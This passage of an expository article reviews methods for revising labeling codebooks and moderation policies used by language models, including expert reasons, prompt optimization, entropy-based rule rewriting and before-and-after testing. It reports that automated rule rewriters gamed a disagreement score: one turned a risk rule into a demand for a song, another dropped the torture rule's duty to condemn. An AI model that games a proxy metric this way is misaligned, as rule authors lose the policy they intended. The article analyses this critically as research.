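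GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote the 24 entries that the experts had used as labels. Its instructions were to add a new rule only if an expert's reason supported it, to list the reasons behind every field it changed, and to note in the new entry if two experts' reasons implied different rules.

To test each codebook, the six models used it to label the 4,032 expert-labeled utterances, which came from other tutoring sessions. The researchers combined the six votes by eight different methods and averaged the results:

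| Codebook | Labels open to revision | Accuracy | F1 on the ten most disputed labels | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial codebook, January 2026 | – | 53.4% | 0.295 | – |
| Revised by the model alone | 30 | 53.1% | 0.323 | none |
| Edited drafts, other labels unchanged | 12 | 52.0% | 0.263 | 0.9 hours |
| Edited drafts, other labels revised by the model | 30 | 53.7% | 0.346 | 0.9 hours |
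| Answers to questions, best version | 25 | 60.5% | 0.526 | 3.0 hours |
| Labels with reasons | 24 | 64.9% | 0.568 | 2.8 hours |
| Experts' own codebook, July 2026 | 30 | 57.8% | 0.429 | about 300 hours on the whole project |

Labels with reasons raised accuracy by 11.5 points over the initial codebook, or about 460 more correctly labeled utterances. F1 nearly doubled on the ten labels the models had disagreed about most, but rose only from 0.660 to 0.727 on the ten they had disagreed about least.

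The experts' answers were more useful when the model could do more with them. Accuracy was 56.2% when GPT-5.6 Sol had only the answers, and 58.0% when it also had its own written diagnosis of the ambiguities. It reached 60.5% when the model could also revise labels outside the 12 if an expert's answer covered them. An answer about where one label ends also shows where its neighbor begins, so it makes sense to revise both entries. On the video platform, a ruling on the crane request belongs in both the provision on climbing questions and the ban on stunts.

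Both experts rated the questions seven out of seven for mental effort. They also gave the questions a seven for revealing distinctions they hadn't considered before, even though they had just spent six months on the codebook. Labeling with reasons averaged 3.5 for effort and 5.5 for new distinctions. Zeyu He and colleagues suggest that the questions may be most useful early in a project, when the experts are still working out what they mean.

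### Why editing a draft did so little

The drafting model had the disputed utterances and the arguments on each side, but no information about which side the experts would take. Zeyu He and colleagues think this is why its revisions failed. The model could only guess in boundary cases, and a wrong guess produces a rule that reads as clearly as a right one. For example, a model drafting a revision from the dispute over the news clip might write that thrilling footage always counts as encouragement. A reviewer who approved that sentence because it was clear would change the policy unintentionally.

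Experts can catch such mistakes, but they have to find them in fluent text and then write something better. Two experts each reviewed six labels, which took one of them 26 minutes and the other 81. A codebook with their edits and the original wording everywhere else did slightly worse than the original codebook.

An earlier test suggests that the experts' choices are hard to guess. The researchers took 336 utterances on which the two experts had at first disagreed, gave each expert's label to a separate copy of GPT-4o, and had the two copies debate for up to ten rounds. The debates ended on the label that the experts eventually agreed on in only 52.1% of cases. Adding a profile of each expert reduced this to 47.6%. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might do better.

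Automatic prompt optimization has the same gap. A model repeatedly rewrites an instruction and keeps the versions that score better, and the scores usually come from reference labels. Zeyu He and colleagues tested what happens without reference labels, using labels on which the models agreed as substitutes for correct answers. They adapted two published methods: APO, in which a model criticizes an instruction based on its failures, and SPO, in which a model judges which outputs are better.

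On a separate set of 586 utterances, the initial codebook scored 55.0%, the APO version 51.2% and the SPO version 48.7%. A likely reason for the lower scores is that cases on which the models already agree provide little information about where to draw a disputed line. If the agreed label is wrong, the optimizer also works toward the models' shared mistake. The researchers caution that the result applies to the versions they tested and does not establish a general limit on the technique.

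People who revise instructions without reference labels also have trouble. *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) asked 20 participants to write and improve a prompt for a model to rate the sentiment of tweets on a five-point scale. Participants could read the model's labels after each round, but had no labels of their own to compare them with. After four or more rounds, only nine had improved the model's accuracy, measured against labels they assigned at the end of the session. Many finished with a worse prompt than they had started with. DSPy, an automatic optimization tool, didn't reliably improve their prompts, because participants had checked too few labels for it to learn from.

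He, Naphade and Huang conclude that people should label at least a small set of cases by hand before revising. Labeling with reasons includes this step, since the experts label particular cases before anyone changes the wording.

### How far the result carries

The two experts had already finished the six-month codebook before they began these tasks, and they had also produced the test labels. Their three hours of labeling therefore drew on roughly 300 hours each of earlier work. Experts new to a project might give reasons that contradict one another, or change their minds a month later. Zeyu He and colleagues present their method as a way to shorten months of codebook revision to days, but the experiment supports only the narrower claim that experts who already know where they want to draw the lines can convey them to a model in a few hours, if they rule on well-chosen cases.

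The comparison between the three methods isn't entirely fair either. Both experts edited drafts first, answered questions next and labeled cases last, with a week or two between tasks, so practice would have helped labeling the most. One said afterwards that the quality of their responses had changed as they worked. Editing also covered different labels from the other two methods, including the four that models disagreed on least, where there was little to gain. I expect a fairer trial would narrow the gap but probably not close it, because the editing method leaves the experts' knowledge out of the draft.

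It is unclear how much of the seven-point lead over the experts' own July codebook comes from the disputed cases and how much from the drafting, because the experts wrote that codebook themselves and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the text that scored higher. A useful further test would be to have GPT-5.6 Sol redraft the July codebook without changing its rules. Redrafting did not improve the January codebook, but the July version contains far more of the experts' decisions, and a redraft might make them easier for models to apply.

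No one tested the new codebook on people either. Zeyu He and colleagues acknowledge that a text that works best for models may be less readable or useful to humans. This may not matter much in a research project that labels transcripts by machine. But on a video platform, human reviewers apply the same policy to appeals, and users need to understand it before they post. The platform could keep a separate version for people, but then it would have to make sure both versions lead to the same decisions.

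Even with the best codebook, the models disagreed with the experts on more than a third of the utterances. Some of these disagreements are not mistakes, because the experts had accepted more than one label for 6.1% of the utterances but the scoring counted only the first, and because the experts never updated older labels to match later rules. Both problems affect every codebook in the table. The two best methods beat the July codebook under all eight ways of combining votes, but all eight summarize the same votes, from one project with two experts.

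### Repairing one part of a rule

Labeling with reasons led to changes in 24 entries at once. When only one rule has failed, a much smaller change may be enough if the policy's writers can tell which part of the rule is wrong. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) describes a system that makes this easier. The system checks non-disclosure agreements, contracts in which companies promise to keep each other's information secret, against one company's internal policy. It turns each guideline into true-or-false questions about the contract and a logical formula that combines the answers. A language model answers the questions, and an ordinary program applies the formula.

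Under one sample rule, a contract is objectionable if it treats written information as confidential without requiring a confidentiality mark, or spoken information as confidential without requiring written confirmation. Before building the formula, a model rewrote the rule to capture its purpose as well as its original wording. It added contracts that expressly waive marking, which the original rule didn't mention, on the ground that they create the same problem.

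Malik and colleagues describe three cases in which people reviewed a doubtful result. In one, a question asked whether the contract required a confidentiality mark "at the time of disclosure". The policy had no condition on timing, so the model could answer "no" for a contract that required marking. The reviewers reworded the question to ask whether the party disclosing the information had to mark it, and did not change the formula.

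In another case, the model had answered every question correctly, but the formula combined the answers too broadly and flagged a contract that the reviewers considered acceptable. They simplified the formula and tested it on several clauses with different structures, since a repair that fits only the disputed contract could fail on the next one. Other rules could still use the conditions they removed.

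The third time, the questions and the formula both worked as intended. The rule flagged a clause, and the legal reviewers decided, after considering the rest of the contract, that the contract needed no change. They recorded an exception for it and kept the rule as it was, because an amendment might have made the rule too narrow for later contracts.

The three accounts are anonymized and don't give accuracy figures before and after each repair. The finished system matched the company's reviewers on 93.4% of 475 decisions, compared with 75.8% for the same model given only the policy and the contract, but that difference reflects the whole design. Calling every contract compliant would have scored 86.5%. The accounts still provide a useful sequence of checks: whether the reader misunderstood a question, whether the rule combines its conditions wrongly, and whether the case is simply unusual.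 The video platform could treat the stunt team's trailer as the reviewers treated the third contract, by allowing the trailer, noting the reason, and leaving the ban unchanged until more trailers show whether professional stunts need their own provision.

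## Rewriting rules automatically to reduce disagreement

The reviewers who repaired the rules on non-disclosure agreements knew what their company wanted from a contract. Luxi He and colleagues tested whether a model without that knowledge can rewrite a rule, guided mainly by how much different readings of the rule disagree. They first described the experiments in September 2025, and Dong and colleagues cite a later version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (2026). In the 2025 version, disagreement fell by 72% to 95% on the five rules they revised. At least one of those rules also required less than before, and the score that guides the rewriting doesn't measure such changes.

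### What the algorithm minimizes

The method needs a number for how much interpreters disagree about a scenario, which in these experiments is a user's prompt and a chatbot's reply. Each interpreter decides whether the reply complies with the rules. The disagreement over scenario $s$ under rule set $C$, written $D_C(s)$, is the entropy of these verdicts, calculated as in the tutoring project but without the division by $\log_2 n$. With only two possible verdicts, it already runs from 0 to 1. The best rule set is then

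$$C^{*} = \arg\min_{C}\Bigl[\,\max_{s} D_C(s) + \lambda\,\Omega(C)\Bigr].$$

The score for each candidate rule set, $C$, is the interpreters' disagreement on the scenario that divides them most, plus a penalty, $\lambda\Omega(C)$. $\Omega(C)$ can measure how far the text departs from the original, how long it is or how hard it is to read, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. The best candidate is the one with the lowest score.

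Under this objective, one scenario that splits readers evenly counts heavily against a draft, even if the draft is clear elsewhere. In practice, the researchers' methods both minimize the average disagreement over a sample of scenarios, so the draft selected can still leave a few of them as disputed as before. The researchers also revised each rule separately, so they did not account for conflicts between rules.

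The objective has no term for the correct verdict. Luxi He and colleagues count an interpretation as reasonable if it relies on the rule's text, has a legal or practical justification and contains no contradictions, so two incompatible readings can both qualify. The algorithm favors any draft that reduces disagreement between them, even if the reading that prevails is not the one the rule's author would have chosen.

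### Twelve readers from one model

A single judge model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, plays all the interpreters. It reads each rule 12 times, each time with a different reading strategy in its prompt. Under the "narrow" strategy, it applies the ordinary meaning of the words and ignores their purpose. Under the "broad" one, it serves the purpose even where that means departing from the literal text. The other ten strategies come from canons of interpretation, the rules of thumb that courts use to read statutes. One treats any list in a rule as complete, and another refuses to stretch a rule to situations it doesn't address. (The same strategies can also serve as reading instructions for a rule whose text stays unchanged.)

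With 12 yes-or-no votes, only seven levels of disagreement are possible:

| Split | 12–0 | 11–1 | 10–2 | 9–3 | 8–4 | 7–5 | 6–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1 |

The researchers treated a conversation as highly disputed if its entropy was at least 0.9, which required at least four of the 12 readings to disagree with the rest. Their formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, but it must be 2, because with natural logarithms the maximum score would be about 0.69.

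The rules came from the principles that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. Luxi He and colleagues rewrote 56 of these principles, which gave advice on choosing between two answers, as requirements for a single answer. They applied the rewritten rules to 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT, and kept the five rules with the highest average entropy.

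### Two ways of searching for wording

For each of the five rules, the researchers drew two separate sets of 20 highly disputed conversations. One set supplies examples to the model that rewrites the rule, and the other, the development set, is for scoring its drafts. The simpler method works by prompting alone:

1. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, receives the rule and three disputed conversations with their disagreement scores. Its instructions are to make the rule clearer, to keep its core intent and not to tailor it to a particular scenario.
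2. The model writes ten candidate revisions.
3. The judge model applies every candidate, under all 12 strategies, to the 100 development conversations for the five rules.
4. The candidate with the lowest average entropy becomes the new rule.
5. The process repeats for up to ten rounds and stops early if a round lowers the average by less than 0.01.

One round takes 12,000 judgments, which would be impractical with human readers.

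The second method uses reinforcement learning to train the rewriting model itself. The model writes three revisions of a rule, each revision earns a reward, and training makes revisions like the better-scoring ones more likely. The reward for turning rule $c$ into $c'$ is

$$r(c') = 0.8\,\bigl(1 - \bar{D}_{c'}\bigr) + 0.2\,\bigl(1 - E(c, c')\bigr),$$

where $\bar{D}_{c'}$ is the average entropy on the development conversations and $E(c,c')$ is the edit distance, which counts changed characters and runs from 0 to 1. The model never sees the disputed conversations and learns about them only through the reward. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each rule and another copy on all five rules in turn, for 100 steps each.

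### Results on 5,000 new conversations

The researchers tested the rules on 5,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations that they had kept out of the rewriting. The copy trained on all five rules wrote the versions they selected:

| Original: "Your response must …" | Revision: "Your response must …" | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery, cruelty … | not promote or condone torture, slavery, cruelty … | 0.265 | 0.027 |
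| respect everyone's privacy, independence, reputation … | not infringe upon anyone's privacy, independence, reputation … | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect the right to freedom of thought, conscience … | not contain any content that violates the right to freedom of thought … | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
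| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The average would be 0.413 if a single reading dissented in every conversation. It would be 0.033 if one reading dissented in about 8% of conversations and the rest were unanimous. The real votes will have been less regular, but the fall is large on either measure.

The baseline for the original rule on overall threats to humanity is puzzling. Disagreement averaged 0.287 on the 1,000 conversations used to select the rules but 0.413 on the 5,000 used for testing. If both sets were random samples from the same pool, a gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Even measured from the lower figure, the revision removed almost nine tenths of the disagreement.

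To find out whether the revisions had changed the rules' meaning, the researchers asked seven people to compare each revision with its original. An annotator gave 1 if the meaning was mostly the same, −1 if it had changed significantly and 0 if unsure. The five selected revisions averaged between 0.43 and 1, and a majority accepted each of them. (The averages suggest that only six people scored the rule on freedom of thought and only five the one on overall threats.)

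The prompting method did much worse. Luxi He and colleagues report that it failed the check, although its revision of the privacy rule passed according to their own scores. Its most striking failure was turning the rule on long-term risks into a requirement to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme." Six of the seven annotators found a significant change of meaning, and the seventh was unsure.

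That revision had produced the least disagreement, despite the instructions to preserve the rule's intent and avoid tailoring it to particular scenarios. Few replies contain a song, so the interpreters presumably agreed that nearly all replies broke the rule.

### How a weaker rule can score better

The rewrite of the rule on torture removed a duty to take a stand, which is a less obvious loss. A reply that "discourages and opposes" torture, as in the original wording, has to speak against it, whereas one that merely avoids promoting or condoning it can stay silent. In their discussion, the researchers reverse the two versions, treating "discourage and oppose" as the revision and warning that it adds a duty to denounce. But their list of rules, their comparison of old and new texts, and the trained model's recorded output all have "discourage and oppose" as the original.

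To see how this reduced disagreement, suppose a user asks for a pancake recipe and gets one. A literal reader would say the reply breaks the original rule because it does nothing to discourage torture, but a reader who considers the rule's purpose will probably let it pass. Under the revised rule, both readers can agree that a pancake recipe doesn't condone torture. Most of the 5,000 conversations presumably have nothing to do with torture or slavery, and the interpreters could answer only "yes" or "no," with no option to say the rule didn't apply. Much of the improvement may come from a useful clarification of how to judge irrelevant replies.

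The drawback of the revision appears when a conversation does concern torture. If a user asks how a medieval rack worked and the chatbot explains the mechanism without comment, the original rule gives a reader good reason to object, but the revised one probably doesn't. An author who wanted to keep the duty could write: "If the conversation concerns torture, slavery or cruelty, the response must discourage and oppose it." This would settle the pancake case too. But readers could still dispute whether a conversation "concerns" cruelty, so the rule's entropy might exceed 0.027, in which case a search that optimizes only for agreement would reject it.

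The annotators seem to have noticed the difference. The trained copies of the model produced five different revisions of the torture rule. The two that kept the duty to condemn and added nothing else averaged between 0.86 and 1. Two others contained only a prohibition. "Must not promote or condone" averaged 0.43 and passed the majority check, while the nearly identical "must not encourage, condone, or express approval of" averaged 0.29 and failed it. Luxi He and colleagues say the revisions they selected had the lowest entropy among those that passed. If they applied that criterion consistently, the firmer wordings must have divided the interpreters at least as much as the one they chose.

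In an extreme case, the model could replace any of the rules with "Your response must contain at least one word." Every reply complies under every reading strategy, so disagreement is zero and the new rule earns at least 0.8 under the reinforcement-learning reward, even if it shares nothing with the old text. When the model trains on a single rule, every development conversation has an entropy of at least 0.9 under the original wording, so leaving the rule unchanged earns at most 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2, or 0.28, far less than the empty rule. The trained model didn't propose anything like it, perhaps because language models asked to revise a rule rarely answer with an unrelated one, and because another part of the training discourages the model from straying far from its initial behavior.

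The edit-distance term is a weak safeguard because it counts changed characters and ignores meaning. Inserting "not" after "must" reverses the rule on freedom of thought but changes only four characters in a sentence of 116, so the penalty would be less than 0.01. A revision that explains the same rule in new words would incur a much larger penalty.

Entropy also doesn't measure which verdict the interpreters agree on. Under the rule "prioritize actions that reduce global risks," the judge model may have failed almost every ordinary reply, since a pancake recipe doesn't do that, or it may have passed almost all of them because they were harmless. Either would bring the entropy close to zero. But a rule gives little guidance for training a model to prefer one answer over another if nearly all replies pass or nearly all fail. An author should therefore look at the share of replies that comply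 before and after a revision, as well as the entropy.

Luxi He and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not guarantee alignment with the rulemaker's intent," and conclude that people need to review the revisions at the end. An author with a golden set could bring intent into the search by adding a third term to the objective, the share of expert-labeled cases that most interpreters decide wrongly. The song rule would do badly on that term if the set contained sensible replies without songs. Without expert-labeled cases, the search lacks the experts' decisions, as the model-only revision in the tutoring study did.

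### Whether the wording works for other models

The final test used 5,000 new conversations, but all the votes came from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the same model that scored the drafts during the search. The results therefore show that the new wording carries over to other conversations, but not whether another model would read it as consistently.

A separate experiment in the same paper gives some reason for doubt. Luxi He and colleagues gave the original rules to five models with no reading strategy. The models disagreed most about a rule that requires a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality" and fair treatment, with at least one model dissenting in 94% of conversations. Yet when Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct read the rules under the different strategies, that rule was the most stable of all 56. Even the strategies that disagreed most produced an average entropy of only 0.029.

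The five rules that most divided the models did not overlap with the five that most divided the reading strategies. Two of the rules the researchers rewrote, on torture and freedom of thought, were among those the five models disagreed on least, with disagreement in only 24% and 21% of conversations. An organization that runs one policy on several models could therefore rewrite rules on which those models already mostly agree and miss the ones on which they disagree.

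*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem. A model infers a list of principles that might explain people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. An *annotator* model then applies each principle to new pairs, either voting for one of the two answers or declaring the principle inapplicable. An *executor* combines the principles into a final choice. One executor counts the annotator's votes, while another is a language model that reads the whole list and chooses an answer directly.

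These two executors chose the same answer in 73.4% of comparisons, where coin flips would have matched half the time. Dong and colleagues summarize this as different executors of one constitution agreeing only 73% of the time. Since one of the executors just counts votes, the figure shows how much the list leaves open about combining conflicting principles, rather than how differently two models read a principle. Rewriting rules one at a time can't settle how to combine them, even if every reader agrees on what each rule means.

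A second test, in which six models applied the same principles, gives better evidence about differences between readers. When two models both rated a principle relevant, they picked the same answer 72.2% of the time. When a single model repeated the task, its answers matched 80.5% of the time. So much of the apparent disagreement between models is inconsistency within each model, and switching models adds about eight percentage points of disagreement.

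Agreement also varied between stronger and weaker models. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed with one another in 78% to 80% of cases, close to the average when the same model was repeated. Pairs that included GPT-5.4-nano, which the researchers describe as the weakest of the six, agreed in only 65% to 67% of cases. These models are small or older, and current ones may interpret principles more similarly.

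Clifford and colleagues also tried improving the principles automatically. Their procedure discards principles that rarely apply or that predict people's choices poorly, and rewrites borderline ones using examples where they succeed and fail. Unlike the search for agreement, it uses human choices as the target. Agreement between the two executors rose from 73.4% to 78.4%, although the margins of error, about four points either way, overlap. Simple vote counting also became almost as good as the language model at predicting people's choices, at 64.6% compared with 65.5%.

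Agreement between different annotator models barely rose, from 72.2% to 73.0%, and agreement on whether a principle applied at all fell from 82.8% to 80.9%. Clifford and colleagues attribute most of that fall to the weakest model. Many of the rewritten principles contain exceptions, such as preferring concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity," which can make a principle more precise but harder for some readers to apply.

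This is indirect evidence about the five rewritten rules, because the principles in this experiment compare two answers instead of judging one, and the rewriting had a different goal. But it shows that results can improve within one system without different models agreeing more. Luxi He and colleagues could test their revisions directly by giving them to the five models from their other experiment. If the models still disagreed about the rule on torture, the fall from 0.265 to 0.027 would mostly reflect how one model interprets it.

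Clifford and colleagues recommend a more cautious use of automatic methods. Before training on a set of principles, developers can swap the annotator or the executor and see which choices change. People can then inspect the unstable cases and revise the principles.

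## Testing new wording before it takes effect

New wording can fix every case that prompted it and still make the policy worse, because it applies to everything the provision covers. Suppose the invented video platform adopts the exclusion its experts considered for the skyscraper clip: "News reports are allowed unless they show how to copy the stunt." The clip now stays up, but the model may also start allowing videos it used to block correctly, such as those from a channel that reposts rooftop jumps under the title "Breaking news". Nobody had flagged those videos because nobody disputed the blocks, so authors who rerun only the flagged cases won't notice the change.

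The flagged cases are a weak test of the new sentence because its writers had those cases in mind when they wrote it. Agreement between models can't replace a proper check either, since automatic rewriting sometimes made models agree by changing what a rule required.

### Comparing the old text with the new

The platform needs the flagged cases, some held-out cases and a sample of ordinary ones. Held-out cases are disputed cases of the same kind that the authors kept back while rewriting. The ordinary cases should be a random sample of recent videos and messages, minus any of the disputed kind. The test then goes as follows:

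1. Experts label the held-out cases by the rule they intend, before anyone runs the new text on them. They also correct any label in the golden set that the revision deliberately overturns. Otherwise the test will count the intended change as an error.
2. The model decides all the cases under the old text and again under the new one, with nothing else changed. It also decides them a second time under the old text.
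3. The authors list every case on which the old and new texts lead to different decisions.
4. A reviewer says which decision is right in each of those cases, without knowing which text produced it.
5. The authors adopt the new wording, drop it, or amend it and test again.

The second run of the old text shows how many decisions change when the wording stays the same. A model can contradict its own earlier answers, as the models in Clifford and colleagues' experiment did. If two runs of the platform's old text differ on 30 of 2,000 videos, 40 changes under the new text are weak evidence that the new wording affected decisions.

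Reviewers need to read only the cases where the new wording changes the decision. If the decision is the same under both wordings, the case gives no reason to prefer either one, even if the decision is wrong. The sample of ordinary cases can therefore include thousands without taking reviewers much time.

### How the verdict depends on the number of disputed cases

Suppose the platform tests the new wording on 15 held-out cases that the old wording decides wrongly and on 2,000 ordinary cases. The new wording fixes 12 of the 15. It also changes 40 of the ordinary decisions, 25 for the worse and 15 for the better, a net loss of 10, or 0.5% of the ordinary cases.

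Twelve gains minus ten losses would suggest a small improvement, but that sum treats disputed cases as if they made up 15 of every 2,015. What matters is their actual share of the platform's traffic. If that share is $p$, the net gain per case is

$$G = 0.8\,p - 0.005\,(1-p).$$

The result is zero when $p$ is about 0.6%, or one case in 161. For every 100,000 cases, the platform can expect:

| Share of disputed cases | Disputed cases fixed | Net loss on ordinary cases | Overall result |
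|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 1,600 | 490 | 1,110 more correct decisions |
| 1 in 161 | 497 | 497 | no change |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80 | 500 | 420 fewer correct decisions |

The same wording is therefore a clear improvement for a platform full of stunt news but a mistake for one that mostly hosts cooking videos. Flag counts are a poor estimate of $p$ because many disputed cases go unflagged. Counting the disputed cases in the random sample before removing them gives a better estimate, but if the true share were one in 1,000, a sample of 2,000 would contain only about two.

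These test results are also less certain than they look. Fixing 12 of 15 disputed cases is consistent with a true fix rate anywhere from about 55% to 93%. If the wording had no net effect on ordinary cases, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15 would still occur about 15% of the time. Testing 10,000 ordinary cases would reduce the uncertainty about the effect on them, but it would mean reviewing about 200 changed decisions instead of 40.

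The formula gives every mistake the same weight. If the 25 bad changes let through videos that teach teenagers to jump off bridges, the platform may reject the wording even where disputed cases are common.

Before dropping the revision, though, the policy writers should read those 25 cases together. Perhaps 18 of them are reposted jumps with titles that sound like news. The writers could add, "A title that calls a video news does not make it a news report." If this restores all 18 decisions and changes nothing else, 7 bad changes remain against 15 good ones, and the revision helps no matter how rare disputed cases are. But they wrote that sentence to fit those 18 videos, so they need to test it on a fresh sample.

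### New errors in refined guidelines

Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, used different cases to rewrite the guidelines than to test them. Their models had to mark every mention of a disease in three collections of summaries of biomedical papers. In two of the collections, they also had to mark other things, such as chemicals. Each collection came with guidelines written for human annotators and with experts' annotations.

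A model first annotated ten documents under the existing guidelines. A program compared its annotations with the experts' and identified the most frequent kind of mismatch. The model then contrasted those mistakes with cases it had handled correctly, wrote a general rule with an exception, and added the rule to the guidelines. Its instructions were to keep the correct cases correct. This process repeated until agreement with the experts reached an F1 of 0.9 or a revision brought no improvement, in which case the researchers discarded that revision. They tested the final guidelines on 100 other documents.

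The original guidelines improved scores much more than refining them did. On the collection of disease names, GPT-5 scored 0.46 with a short instruction, 0.73 with the original guidelines and 0.76 with the refined ones. Refinement raised the score in all nine combinations of three models and three collections, by between 0.008 and 0.054. Only four of these gains were statistically significant, even though the researchers tested only for improvement, which makes a gain easier to call significant.

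A rule added to fix one kind of error can affect other cases. GPT-5 had overlooked conditions that appear in lists, as in "a family with microcephaly, mental retardation, and short stature", so a new rule required it to mark each item in such a list. Missed mentions of this kind fell from seven to one on the ten documents, and five mistakes of a different kind disappeared. But GPT-5 also began to mark "copper accumulation" as a disease in a sentence about a disorder that causes it, although it had correctly left those words unmarked before. The rule's exception for biological processes didn't prevent this error.

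The overall score rose, so the revision presumably fixed more errors than it introduced. But an author who sees only the score can't tell whether the new errors are tolerable or easy to remove. Kim and colleagues note that there is no standard way to check the quality of guidelines. They also acknowledge that ten documents may be too few to reveal the common mistakes or to decide when to stop.

### Revising with and without test cases

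People who revise a prompt often judge the new version by impression. For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five practitioners who build applications on language models. One described three developers entering about 100 queries over an hour or two and keeping the prompt if the results looked good. Another said formal human review was feasible only about once a month.

Impressions are an unreliable guide to whether new wording is better. In *Prompting in the Dark*, 20 people revised their prompts without reference labels. Nine improved their prompts, ten did worse, and one stayed level. Average accuracy rose only from 0.542 to 0.553 over four revisions.

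Seeing more cases may have helped, since six of the ten participants who received 50 labeled tweets per round improved, compared with three of the ten who received only ten tweets. Reading the model's explanations may have hurt. Only two of the eight participants who used them improved, compared with seven of the 12 who didn't, and the eight also ended up with labels more like one another's. He, Naphade and Huang suggest that the explanations drew people towards the model's view instead of helping them express their own. The groups are small, and in both comparisons the group that did worse happened to start with higher accuracy, which left it less room to improve. Still, a reviewer judging changed decisions would be wise to decide first and read the model's reasons afterwards.

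Lee and Kahng's tool builds a set of test cases while its user edits the policy. It proposes posts that the current text might handle badly. When the user marks a decision as wrong and gives a reason, the tool writes three similar posts to test whether the reason applies to them too, then suggests a revision. The tool adds all these posts to the test set. After each revision, it reruns the whole set and shows the old and new decisions side by side.

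Sixteen university students in South Korea each wrote two moderation policies, one for a campus forum and one for restaurant reviews. They wrote one with the tool and the other with a plain editor, and had ten minutes for each. The plain editor let them add their own test cases but offered no generated posts or suggestions. Afterwards they labeled 20 real posts, eight of them borderline, by their own standards, and the researchers checked how well each policy reproduced those labels.

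| | Plain editor | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| F1 against the participant's own labels | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Cases in the test set | 7.9 | 14.2 |
| Share of test cases that exposed an error | 27% | 52% |
| Length of the policy in words | 81 | 111 |
| Versions saved | 3.9 | 4.3 |

Participants revised about equally often in both conditions, so extra rounds of editing don't explain the difference. The test cases, the suggested wording, or both could explain it, because the plain editor had neither. A simulation with artificial users, who followed fixed rules, partly answers this question. One round with reasons and similar posts raised accuracy on the held-out posts from 0.40 to 0.50, while a round without them raised it only to 0.43. Each further round helped less, and accuracy leveled off just below 0.6, which is low for a choice between two labels.

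A test set built from failures can't replace a sample of ordinary cases. About half of its cases are ones the model once got wrong, so it can show whether an old mistake has come back, but not how often a revision spoils decisions nobody questioned. The set also keeps growing, and one participant asked for a way to hide cases whose results never change.

To save labor, the tool has a second model mark the new decisions as correct or incorrect, based on the user's earlier labels, and the user can overrule it. One participant found its marks mostly right but worried that some people would stop thinking for themselves. On the video platform, a model could reasonably sort the 40 changed decisions into groups, but a person should decide which changes are for the worse, because both models might misread the wording in the same way.

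### Small edits and longer policies

Policy writers may be tempted to skip testing because editing a sentence takes only seconds. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue that a policy in a prompt needs evaluation before use, including sensitivity analyses, which measure how much the decisions depend on details of the prompt. They report no measurements, so the evidence has to come from experiments with other aims.

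In Lee and Kahng's experiment, participants' final policies changed an average of 3.3 of the 20 decisions made under their starting policy when they used the plain editor, and 4.3 when they used the tool. The share would probably be lower on ordinary posts, since the researchers deliberately included many borderline ones. Four people's edits in the plain editor changed none of the decisions, so the amount of text an author changes is a poor guide to how many decisions will change. Authors can also test the new wording by paraphrasing it, as Chakrabarti and colleagues did to find unstable words. If the new exclusion works only in one exact phrasing, the authors probably haven't expressed the rule clearly enough for the model to rely on it.

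The effect of length seems to depend on the model. The large models that Kim and colleagues tested did better with the full guidelines than with a short instruction, and better still after refinement added to the guidelines. But in a pilot, Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, scored 0.101 with the short instruction, 0.067 with the guidelines and 0.051 after refinement. Two other small models each improved at one step and declined at the other. Their scores were so low throughout that they may have been unable to do the task. Still, two small models in Nakamura and colleagues' study also had trouble with longer instructions, and OpenAI advises keeping policies for gpt-oss-safeguard short.

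An author can check whether length is the problem by testing a shorter sentence that states the same rule. If the shorter version still corrects the 12 decisions and makes fewer ordinary decisions wrong, it is better. The result holds only for the model tested, so the platform should repeat the comparison when it replaces the model.

### Reference answers that change

A test needs correct answers, and the people who supply them don't always apply the same standard throughout. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which nine practitioners wrote automatic checks for a model that extracted well-known names from tweets. The practitioners graded the model's answers as good or bad while working out what the checks should require.

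The participants' criteria changed as they graded, which the researchers called *criteria drift*. Some added criteria after seeing unexpected kinds of error, and others reinterpreted existing ones. Two people at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but later accepted answers if most items were proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an answer they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because people adapt them to whatever the model produces.

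Later work has measured how stable such judgments are. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them it would return. The two ratings agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59, where 1 is perfect. One person's score had to change by more than 4.4 points on the ten-point scale to clearly exceed the noise. The average rose by 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant, so most of the "drift" in the title looks like inconsistent scoring, with some ratings going up and others down.

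That inconsistency can still mislead. Between the two rounds, the researchers tuned a system to the first ratings and had it select new ideas. Its apparent gains disappeared once they allowed for the change in ratings of the repeated idea. The correction is uncertain because it rests on a single idea per person, but without the repeated idea the researchers would not have known to question the gains.

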